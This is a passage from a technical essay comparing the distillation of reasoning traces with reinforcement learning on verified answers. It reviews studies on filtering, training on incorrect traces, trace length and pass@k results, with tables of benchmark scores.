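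Together with the exponential formula, this suggests that imitation could transfer a reward in the ideal case, though it mostly fails to with real teachers and real files of traces. A student that matched an ideal teacher perfectly would have the same log-ratios to the teacher's starting model, so it would encode the same reward without being trained on it directly. Ng and Russell likewise hoped to extract a reward from an expert's optimal behaviour, and here the expert is a language model.

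Real teachers are usually far from the optimum. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses either no KL penalty or one with β = 0.001 in its experiments with reinforcement learning on mathematics. At β = 0.001, the optimal teacher would multiply the odds of a correct trace by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it would almost certainly solve any training problem the starting model could plausibly ever solve. Training lasts three passes over a few thousand problems and ends long before the teacher reaches that optimum.

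With no penalty, every mix of correct traces is equally good, so the teacher's final mix depends on the course of training. In the three-trace example, the policy gradient raises the long trace's logit by 0.18 and the short one's by 0.06, so a single step of size 1 moves the preference for the long trace from 3:1 to about 3.4:1. The log-ratios would then show a difference in reward between two traces that the verifier scored the same.

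The student is also trained on sampled text, which doesn't include the probabilities that the teacher and its starting model gave each trace, so the ratio between them can't be computed. In the filtered file, the long trace appears three times as often as the short one. Someone who had only this file and assumed that the starting model gave all traces equal probability would infer, with β = 0.5, that the long trace earned 0.55 more reward, although the two rewards are equal. They could not estimate the reward of the wrong trace, because the filter has removed it.

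### What the file leaves out

The filter removes failed attempts, along with any information about which approaches tend to go wrong. Le Roux and colleagues consider this a real drawback, especially on hard problems, where most of the computing goes into discarded attempts.

If a developer adds the failures back to a fixed file with a reward of −1 each, the objective can keep improving forever as the student pushes those traces' probabilities towards zero, and the student eventually breaks down. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples avoids this because once the model stops producing a failure, that failure no longer appears in the training data. Le Roux and colleagues get a similar effect by reducing a failure's weight as the student becomes less likely to produce it, while treating successes as in SFT. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.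 Accuracy kept improving with their method, whereas the naive −1 approach made the model substantially worse. Developers can therefore train on failures, but only if whoever builds the file keeps and labels them.

The student also doesn't learn to score new answers as the verifier does. It can compute the probability of any trace, but this measures how closely the trace resembles the teacher's writing. A fluent trace ending in the wrong answer, 75, may be more probable than a correct one that sums the primes in pairs. Getting a usable scorer from demonstrations requires a separate method that learns an explicit reward.

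Finally, SFT does not correct the student's own mistakes. During training, the student predicts each token after a passage the teacher wrote, but when it later solves a problem alone, it has to continue from its own text. Sun describes this mismatch as the basic difficulty of behaviour cloning. Suppose one in every thousand tokens the student writes is one the teacher never would. Fewer than one trace in 400 would then be free of such tokens at a length of roughly 6,000 tokens, the average for DeepSeek's mathematics examples. Reinforcement learning would score the student's traces, and a teacher that assigned probabilities to the student's text could also correct them. A fixed file of teacher traces provides neither kind of feedback, but it may still help, because traces in R1's style include the teacher's slips followed by its corrections, which teach the student how to recover from similar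 mistakes.

### One bit against thousands of tokens

These losses might seem small next to the amount of text the student gets in exchange. A score of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, a score carries about 0.34 bits on average, and if it succeeds once in a thousand, about 0.01. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *bits per sample* that for most of training, a reinforcement learning sample carries far less information than a supervised learning sample and takes much more compute to generate.

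*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, roughly estimates how much information a model gets from each kind of training. Supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning provides a roughly fixed amount per attempt. When traces are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning therefore provides about a thousand times less information per token. Thinking Machines counts one bit for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so even at one bit per token, the students trained on them received about 800 times as much information.

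But most of those bits concern wording, layout and other things that don't affect whether the answer is right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the few bits from a reward are worth more because all of them concern success at the task. This is slightly overstated, since the verifier accepts attempt 4 and would reject a sound solution whose answer wasn't boxed.

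Morris and colleagues tested the idea by limiting how much a model could change. They trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) to adjust a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 76 per cent on GSM8K before training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91 per cent, and SFT raised it to 83 per cent. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95 and 84 per cent. SFT worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to store a solution's irrelevant details along with its useful structure, because nothing in the training data separates the two.

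However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. SFT used solutions from the dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on a model's own outputs. In a second set of runs, under a different training set-up, they report that the same untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

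*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also says that repeated SFT on a model's own successes works less well than reinforcement learning, and attributes this to irrelevant tokens swamping the signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because on any one problem the two methods' expected gradients point in the same direction when the samples are fresh from the model itself. The difference must come from reusing old samples, from how each method weights the problems, or from noise. Training on failed attempts as well helps reduce the noise. If both right and wrong attempts begin with "Hmm", SFT on the successes raises the probability of "Hmm" every time it appears, while GRPO raises it in the successes and lowers it in the failures, so most of the effect cancels.

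When a model writes its own traces, only the scores add information, because the text contains nothing new to it. A teacher's text does contain something new, but little of it may come from answer checks. The three-trace model's own attempts pass the filter with probability 0.4, so a pass conveys log₂(1 ÷ 0.4), or about 1.3 bits, regardless of the trace's length. By Thinking Machines' count, all the scores in R1-Zero's training amount to about 0.7 megabytes. Even a little information can matter, since 20 bits are enough to specify a six-digit safe code. But the small total means that most of what R1's students learned came from the base model's knowledge and writing habits and from DeepSeek's editing. The results of the answer checks are mixed in with the rest, and the traces don't show which parts came from them.

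## Whether traces must be correct, and what students learn from them

A wrong trace might still be worth imitating, as attempt 2 at the primes problem suggests. It left out 2 and reached 75, so a verifier gives the whole trace 0, but most of its tokens would also appear in a good solution. A student trained on it learns mostly how to list primes, add them in steps and box the result, and only a little about reaching 75.

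Several groups have tested whether traces must be correct by removing the correctness filter, or by reversing it so that only wrong traces remain. Their students usually improve anyway, sometimes almost as much as students trained on correct traces. These results don't show that distillation can do without ground truth, partly because of the kinds of mistake the traces contained and partly because of how the teachers learned to write them.

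### Training without the filter

OpenThoughts is an open-source project that builds training data for reasoning models. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose the questions, the teacher and the traces. To test filters on mathematics data, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 solutions, applied a filter, drew 31,600 of the survivors and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They scored each student on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. These are some of the results:

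| Filter | Traces used | Average, all tests | Average, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| English only | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 | 64.5 |

The random half is the fair comparison, because the unfiltered run had twice as much data. It beat verification by 1.6 points overall (standard error about 0.5) and by 3.4 on mathematics (standard error about 1). The worst rule in the table, removing traces with long paragraphs, cut the coding average from 14.9 to 5.7. DeepSeek applied the same rule to its 800,000 examples. Other filters did better on coding and science data, but Guha and colleagues judged the benefit too small to justify discarding traces and left filtering out of their final recipe.

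Verification may have failed here for reasons that have little to do with correctness. The language model that judged the traces may have thrown out good ones. Filtering also tilts the set towards easy questions, because a teacher fails more often on hard ones. At an earlier step, Guha and colleagues had found that choosing mathematics questions with long answers, a rough sign of difficulty, gave results about 4 per cent better than choosing at random. A correctness filter may therefore remove useful questions along with bad traces.

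In an appendix they return to an older dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, in which most traces had passed answer matching or unit tests. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.9 when trained on the verified data and 45.0 when trained on an unverified version. At 32 billion parameters, verified data did better, averaging 64.5 against 62.1. The unverified version is presumably larger, since nothing has been removed from it, which could explain why the smaller student did better on it but not why the larger one did worse. Perhaps larger students copy the details of a trace more closely and so are harmed more by its errors, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for that.

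The same appendix has a cleaner test on code. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote unit tests for the Python solutions in a pool of 45,000 examples. Guha and colleagues trained one student on 16,000 examples that had gone through this check and another on 16,000 chosen at random. The student trained on the random examples scored higher on LiveCodeBench, with 38.5 against 36.0, and on two other programming benchmarks. Generated tests can be wrong, and DeepSeek had screened its own tests against submissions whose correctness was already known.

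A stricter answer-matching program cut OpenThoughts-114K to 83,000 examples, and the student's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 89.0 to 82.2. But that student also trained on a quarter less data. None of these runs provides good evidence for filtering a strong teacher's output. However, most of them test an imperfect filter, and all of them keep the correct traces in the training data.

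### Keeping only the wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether models can learn from incorrect traces. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, attempt each of 3,000 competition-style problems 16 times. A program marked 22,222 of the 48,000 attempts correct and 25,778 incorrect. They then fine-tuned separate copies of four student models on the correct and incorrect traces. Across five mathematics benchmarks, training on incorrect traces produced 94.7 per cent of the gain from training on correct ones, averaged over the students and two versions of the loss.

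In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with teachers weaker than their students. Each teacher wrote one solution per problem for the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the researchers sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was correct. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem from a stronger model and, where possible, kept one right and one wrong. One of their tasks was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target.

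The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The rows with Qwen3-4B as teacher come from Yu and colleagues and use the ordinary loss. The rows with Qwen2.5 teachers come from Yuan and colleagues, and the rows with a Gemma teacher come from the Countdown experiment.

| Teacher | Student | Untrained | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
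| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7 | 50.8 | 43.8 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 81% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 36 | 16 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 38 | 21 | 55% |

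Training on incorrect traces beat no training in every row, but using them instead of correct traces removed anywhere from none to more than half of the gain. Differences in experimental design explain some of that variation. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the incorrect file is 16 per cent larger, and it must contain a larger share of traces from hard problems, because a problem that the teacher solves once in 16 attempts supplies 15 incorrect traces and one correct trace. If hard problems make better training material, they would hide some of the damage done by the errors. In most of the runs, students trained on incorrect traces also wrote slightly longer solutions, which suggests that the incorrect traces were longer too.

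Yuan and colleagues used one solution per problem, so their correct and wrong files have no problems in common, and a more accurate teacher produces a smaller wrong file. Their students trained on wrong traces may therefore have done worse partly because they had too little data. The averages also depend heavily on one of the five benchmarks, which has only 40 questions that each student answered once. It accounts for 4 of the 7 points separating correct from wrong traces for the smallest student, and 3 of the 3.9 points for the largest. On MATH500, the largest student scored 83.8 after training on correct traces and 83.2 after training on wrong ones.

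The Countdown files each held 7,131 traces, and here correct traces were about twice as good. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the task, which needs a precise sequence of operations. How they chose the incorrect traces may also matter. They kept only those whose final expression obeyed the rules but missed the target, so each trace must contain a miscalculation or a failure to compare the total with the target. A student that copies this learns to stop searching too early.

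For someone without an answer key, the relevant comparison is between training on correct traces and training on all traces. When Yuan and colleagues stopped filtering out incorrect traces, their students scored 5.2 points lower with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, 3.2 lower with the 7-billion one and 1.1 lower with the 14-billion one. This shrinking gap is roughly what one would expect, because better teachers produce fewer incorrect traces. It also fits the OpenThoughts results, where the teacher was R1. Yuan and colleagues' headline figure, that weak teachers recover about 94 per cent of the benefit of reinforcement learning, comes from the filtered traces and uses the weak teacher's score as its baseline instead of the untrained student's.

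### Small slips and wholly false reasoning

Yu and colleagues print two traces for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. In both, the teacher simplifies each factor, writes out the product and cancels nearly everything. The correct trace ends with 502. In the other, the teacher starts counting one term too late and ends with 503/2, so only a few tokens differ in substance. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are nearly correct in this way because a competent teacher wrote them, and that their result applies best to local mistakes.

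Chandra and colleagues looked at what happens with worse mistakes. They asked Gemma-2-27B, an instruction-tuned Google model, to write thoroughly flawed solutions to MATH problems, complete with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct traces in different proportions and trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on each mixture. On MATH500 it scored:

| Training traces | Accuracy |
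|---|---|
| All correct | 23% |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 19% |
| One quarter thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| Half thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| Three quarters thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| All thoroughly flawed | 8% |

Before any training, the student solved 12 per cent of the problems without worked examples in its prompt and 17 per cent with four. Training only on nonsense therefore made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong answers helped about as much as training on a set in which three-quarters of the traces were correct and the rest were worthless.

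The correctness of a final answer is also a poor guide to the correctness of the reasoning behind it. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, they judged four fundamentally flawed. Because of this mismatch, an experiment that compares traces with right and wrong answers will understate how much correct reasoning matters. The studies that kept only wrong-answer traces show that a competent teacher's failures are useful training text, but not that students learn equally well whether or not the steps make sense.

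### What carries over to new problems

Yu and colleagues propose the "behavioural hypothesis" that a student mainly learns ways of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through, and applies them to knowledge it already has. They credit an earlier paper by Dacheng Li and colleagues, *Language models can easily learn to reason from demonstrations* (2025), which compared the structure of traces with perturbed content and argued that structure was crucial.

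They first tested whether students memorise the errors. After three passes over incorrect traces, the Qwen3-4B-Base student answered 34.6 per cent of the training problems correctly, up from 13.1 per cent before training. Training on correct traces raised the score to 36.4 per cent. A student that had memorised the wrong answers would have got worse. Up to 16 failed attempts at the same problem can end in many different answers, so there may be no single wrong answer to memorise.

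In another test, they chose problems that the student already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Only 444 problems qualified for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. They sampled the teacher repeatedly on these problems until they had about as many traces as in the main experiment. Students trained on these traces improved nearly as much on the benchmarks as students trained on 3,000 random problems. The students could have learned little from the easy problems themselves, so the traces must have taught them something more general.

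The variety of problems mattered just as little when the number of sampled traces stayed fixed. Yu and colleagues compared 500 problems with 128 attempts each, 16,000 problems with four each, and several mixtures in between, keeping only the correct attempts. The Qwen3-4B-Base student averaged 43.8 per cent at both extremes, and the Llama student averaged 29.1 and 28.8. With R1 as the teacher, Guha and colleagues found that sampling several answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, and that mixing more than two sources of questions made the students worse.

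Even the subject of the traces seems to be partly interchangeable. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions, its average on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.1 to 44.6 with correct traces and to 43.7 with incorrect ones. Both averages are slightly higher than it reached with mathematics traces.

Part of the explanation is that these base models had a lot of unused ability. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved only 16 per cent of MATH problems with one attempt, but solved 80 per cent at least once in 16 attempts. Across the five benchmarks, training on correct traces almost quadrupled its pass@1, from 6.9 to 26.5, but raised its pass@16 only from 50.5 to 57.5. Training on incorrect traces raised its pass@16 to 56.1. The students mostly became more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Some of the gain may come only from learning to finish the solution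 and present an answer that the marking program can read, which a trace can teach whether or not its answer is right. Because the students already had some of the ability being tested, these results are weak evidence about skills that a student lacks altogether. On Countdown, where the students began at zero, the correctness of the traces mattered much more.

### Length and self-correction

Students seem to copy habits such as the rechecking and changes of direction that fill long traces. Guha and colleagues deleted self-reflection from 12,000 traces, identifying it by phrases such as "wait" and "but wait", which shortened the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328. A student trained on the original traces scored 34.0 on AIME 2024 and 84.0 on MATH500, while one trained on the shortened traces scored 5.0 and 61.8.

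An edit that removes 97 per cent of the text removes more than reflection. As a partial check, Guha and colleagues also trained a student only on traces that were originally under 2,048 tokens, and left the reflection in. These traces averaged 1,343 tokens, and the student scored 16.7 and 70.2, better than the student without reflection and much worse than the one with full-length traces. But the short traces were also fewer and probably came from easier problems, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length, reflection and difficulty.

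Yu and colleagues varied length differently, by having Qwen3-4B answer with and without its extended thinking phase. Traces written without it averaged 1,337 tokens, while traces written with it averaged 9,062 and were full of words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Switching from the shorter traces to the longer ones raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's average from 47.5 to 56.1, but the Llama student's only from 29.2 to 30.3. The effect of long traces therefore appears to depend on the student model.

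These longer traces are also relevant to dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. Yu and colleagues tested a loss that produces the same update. With short solutions from a public dataset, averaging 426 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B reached 33.9 per cent with this loss and 19.9 with the ordinary loss. With the 9,062-token traces, it reached 17.0 per cent with this loss and 46.4 with the ordinary one. Their explanation is that unlikely tokens are mostly noise in a short solution, but in a long one they include the points where the reasoning backtracks or changes approach. A student that learns too little from those tokens also learns too little about when to stop, and this one produced more than 29,000 tokens per answer. The explanation also fits the Llama student, but it fits the two Qwen3 students less well, since they also lost accuracy but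 wrote shorter answers than under the ordinary loss.

A student may not need the whole trace, though. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used reference answers to decide how much of each trace to keep. They had a reasoning model write traces for 1,000 difficult problems and divided each trace into episodes at phrases such as "let me verify". They then gave the opening episodes to an ordinary instruction-following model, adding more until its answer matched the reference answer. Each training example keeps only the episodes the model needed. In about 36 per cent of cases the model needed none, in 26 per cent it needed some, and in the remaining 38 per cent Fan and colleagues kept the full trace.

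Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning models themselves on these shortened traces. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student then used 35 per cent fewer tokens on five mathematics benchmarks, with its average accuracy unchanged at 40.7 per cent. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also used about a third fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 59.3 to 56.4 per cent. Cutting traces hurt the performance of Guha and colleagues' student, but that student was still learning to reason at length, whereas Fan and colleagues started with models that could already do so. The supposedly redundant text had some value even for these models, because training the R1 student on 1,000 full traces raised its accuracy to 43.4 per cent.

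*Hint Tuning* uses the answer key to measure how much reasoning a problem requires, which the text of the trace alone would not reveal, rather than to discard wrong traces. On 68 to 75 per cent of problems, the instruction-following model reached the right answer with a certain number of episodes but then got it wrong when given more.

### How much the student has to change

Chandra and colleagues attribute their results partly to how closely the training text resembles what the student would write anyway. The solutions that come with MATH are correct and written by people, but students learned less from them than from a model's wrong solutions. Gemma-2-2B scored 17 per cent on MATH500 after training on the human solutions and 19 per cent after training on the wrong machine-written ones. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 29 and 40 per cent. Wrong traces also did slightly better than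 correct traces on GSM8K, although each training set had only 594 examples.

To test the idea, they told Gemma-2-27B to paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. The 2-billion-parameter student's score rose from 17 to 20 per cent, and a 9-billion-parameter student's rose from 30 to 37, above the 34 it reached with the teacher's correct traces. The paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the student than the originals, with perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a model) falling from 3.996 to 3.873. This small change may not explain the whole gain. The paraphrasing model could also have made the steps more explicit, despite its instructions.

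Familiarity to the student helps explain why machine-written traces beat human ones, but it doesn't make errors harmless. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.57 on the correct machine-written traces, 0.59 on the thoroughly flawed ones and 0.86 on the human solutions. Although the correct and flawed traces were about equally familiar, the student reached 23 per cent after training on the correct ones and only 8 per cent after training on the flawed ones.

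Closeness between teacher and student also doesn't explain why correct and incorrect traces worked about equally well for Yu and colleagues. Most of their students came from the same model family as the teacher, so the researchers repeated the experiment on the two smallest Qwen3 students with a Google model, Gemma3-12B, as the teacher. Both students improved less than they had with the Qwen teacher, but correct traces beat incorrect ones by only 0.6 points for one student and 0.1 for the other.

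In OpenThoughts, the best teacher was not the most accurate model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scores below R1 on several of the benchmarks, but as a teacher for mathematics it produced a student averaging 44.2, compared with 41.6 for R1's student. QwQ's style may suit a Qwen student better, though Guha and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Ground truth is still needed. The same weights produce a teacher's correct and incorrect traces, so training with answer checks shapes both. When R1 gets a problem wrong, it still tends to recheck its steps and try alternatives, so a student can learn those habits from its incorrect traces.

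How far this applies depends on the teacher. The OpenThoughts experiments used R1, whose training is well documented, and later QwQ-32B, which its makers announced under the title "Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning". Yuan and colleagues took their weak teachers from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on MATH, and had them solve problems from the same dataset. The wrong-answer traces in that study are therefore errors that remained after reinforcement learning on similar problems, possibly the same ones. Two of Fan and colleagues' efficiency claims, that they used a small dataset and no reinforcement learning, likewise depend on reasoning models that inherited their skills, since the R1 students had learned from traces shaped by checks.

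The training history of the models behind the most striking result is missing. Yu and colleagues don't describe how Qwen3-4B or Gemma3-12B learned to reason, and Chandra and colleagues introduce Gemma-2-27B only as a more capable model. Training on answer checks, or on traces from another model trained that way, may well have played a part, but these experiments can't show whether it did.

The experimenters also needed an answer key to assemble a set of only wrong traces and to identify the problems that a student already solves seven times in eight. Only the unfiltered runs show what someone could do without a key.

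Yuan and colleagues come closest to testing directly how a teacher's reinforcement learning affects its students. They trained students on unfiltered traces from teachers with and without that stage. Their Qwen2.5-Math-7B student scored 60.2 on MATH500 before training. Traces from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.2, and traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with it raised the score to 71.2. On the 40-question AMC contest, the student started at about 40 per cent and stayed there after training on the large teacher's traces, but reached 52.5 per cent with the small teacher's. Among teachers without reinforcement learning, increasing the size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement.

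This is decent evidence that something about the reinforcement learning stage carries over into the traces, and that it matters more than the teacher's size or accuracy. The small teacher solved 27.5 per cent of the AMC questions itself, and the large one 42.5 per cent. But the answer check may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning also changes how long a model's solutions are and how tidily they end, and Yuan and colleagues don't report matching the traces for length. A teacher without that stage may also have learned from checked solutions in its pretraining text.

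A better experiment would start with a base model whose pretraining data is fully documented and contains no output from models trained on checked answers. The experimenter would train two teachers from it with the same number of reinforcement learning updates, rewarding one with a working verifier and the other at random. Chandra and colleagues note that other researchers have found that models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the reward signal is incorrect. Without the randomly rewarded teacher, one could therefore mistake the effects of the training procedure for the effects of checking answers.

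Both teachers would then write traces for the same problems. The experimenter would leave the traces unfiltered, match the two sets for length and for the student's starting loss, and train identical students on equal numbers of them. The comparison would also be worth running without the matching, since a verifier may help precisely by making traces longer, and matching for length would then remove the effect under study. If the two students performed equally well, the answer key would have added little that a student could learn by imitation. If the verified teacher's student did better, the experimenter could repeat the comparison using only traces with wrong answers, which the verifier would have rejected, to see whether the advantage remains.

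## Distillation compared with reinforcement learning on the student

A developer with an answer key can also train a small model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts as scored by a verifier. DeepSeek tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, training it on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled student built on the same base model.

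### Same base model, different training

The distilled student did better than the student trained with reinforcement learning on every test that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for both. All figures in the table are percentages, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
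| SFT on the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The other Qwen students scored 28.9 on AIME with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 with 7 billion and 69.7 with 14 billion. The two Llama students scored 50.4 with 8 billion and 70.0 with 70 billion. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student beat Qwen2.5-32B-Zero on AIME with less than a quarter as many parameters, though it did somewhat worse on science and code. Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer.

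DeepSeek concludes that small models trained by reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still do worse than distilled ones. It adds that surpassing human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The distilled student learned from a model 21 times its size, whose development included R1-Zero's 5.3 million graded attempts. Both routes therefore include at least 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the main difference is whether the teacher or the student was trained that way. The result is useful to someone who already has R1's traces and wants a good 32-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't show that distillation takes less compute when the teacher must be trained too.

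Most of the teacher's computing goes to generating attempts, and much less to checking them. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia study of reinforcement learning on R1's students, reports that generating text took about 80 per cent of training time. The study's verifier checked 1,024 mathematics answers in 3.9 seconds, but took 552 seconds to test 1,024 programs. At those speeds, checking 5.3 million attempts would take under six hours if they were all mathematics and 33 days if they were all code.

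A student's developer may not have paid to train the teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic considers distillation generally legitimate, but says competitors can use it to acquire capabilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. It also says DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model to grade answers.

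Which method scores higher depends on the teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat distillation for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one comparison on GSM8K, a base model scored 35.6 per cent, its distilled version 45.1 and its reinforcement-learning version 48.5. The paper reports the same order at 32 billion parameters, where the top-scoring model was DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, a public model trained by reinforcement learning. But that model scored 91.6 on MATH500, and DeepSeek reports 94.3 for its own distilled student, so a better teacher or a different testing procedure might reverse the result.

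### Sampling the same problem hundreds of times

Qwen2.5-32B-Zero might have done worse because it needed more training, or because its own attempts contained too little worth rewarding. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated the second possibility using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They sampled base models and RLVR-trained versions of them up to 1,024 times per problem. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts.

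In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a base model of the same size solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model could guess one correctly in a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces behind the rarest correct answers. Leaving aside one ambiguous case, they found sound reasoning for five of the six hardest problems the base model solved. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

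Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k they tested.

Yue and colleagues argue that this happens because, during RLVR, a model samples from what pretraining has made likely, and text far from that is usually nonsense that earns no reward. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps and the student gets each one right one time in ten, so that it completes the solution once in 100,000 attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, training would have to visit the problem about 6,000 times to produce one success, and until then the problem contributes nothing to the update. A teacher that gets each step right four times in five solves the same problem about once in three attempts.

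SFT on one of those traces immediately raises the probability of all five steps. If it raised each probability only to one half, the student would solve the problem once in 32 attempts, frequently enough for reinforcement learning to start working. The student can therefore acquire abilities that RLVR would not have found from the student's own attempts. The teacher first had to find them, using a better base model and its own graded attempts.

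### Reasoning patterns and new knowledge

A teacher's traces can teach a student reasoning patterns, new knowledge such as facts and techniques, or both. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate these effects. They sampled 256 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and dropped every problem it never solved. QwQ-32B then generated eight solutions to each remaining problem, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on up to four correct ones. They argue that these traces could teach the student reasoning patterns but no new knowledge, because it could already solve all the remaining problems.

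The student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60 to 68 per cent. On AIME 2025 it beat its base model when each had a few attempts per problem, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts increased, much as happens after RLVR. DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion-parameter student, which had learned from the 800,000 examples, stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0 per cent) and the base model solved 17 (56.7 per cent). Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score.

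Kim and colleagues also looked at the 18 MATH500 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. After training on patterns alone, the student no longer solved seven of them. DeepSeek's student stopped solving two, and a version of the base model trained with RLVR stopped solving three. Their explanation for the RLVR losses is convincing. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, only the easier problems determine the update, which can make the rare correct answers even rarer. That can't explain the losses after SFT, where a hard problem with four traces in the file counts as much as an easy one. Those losses may have occurred because the student's output became less varied.

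They conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. DeepSeek's student trained on more than 25 times as many examples, written by a different teacher and probably covering harder problems, so the quantity or difficulty of the examples could account for the difference. Nobody measured how much new knowledge they contained. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may also have guessed or used a clumsy method, in which case the teacher's trace could show it a technique it had never used. A fairer test would use one teacher and two datasets of equal size, one drawn from problems the student sometimes solves and the other from problems it never solves.

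### When reinforcement learning does extend a model's range

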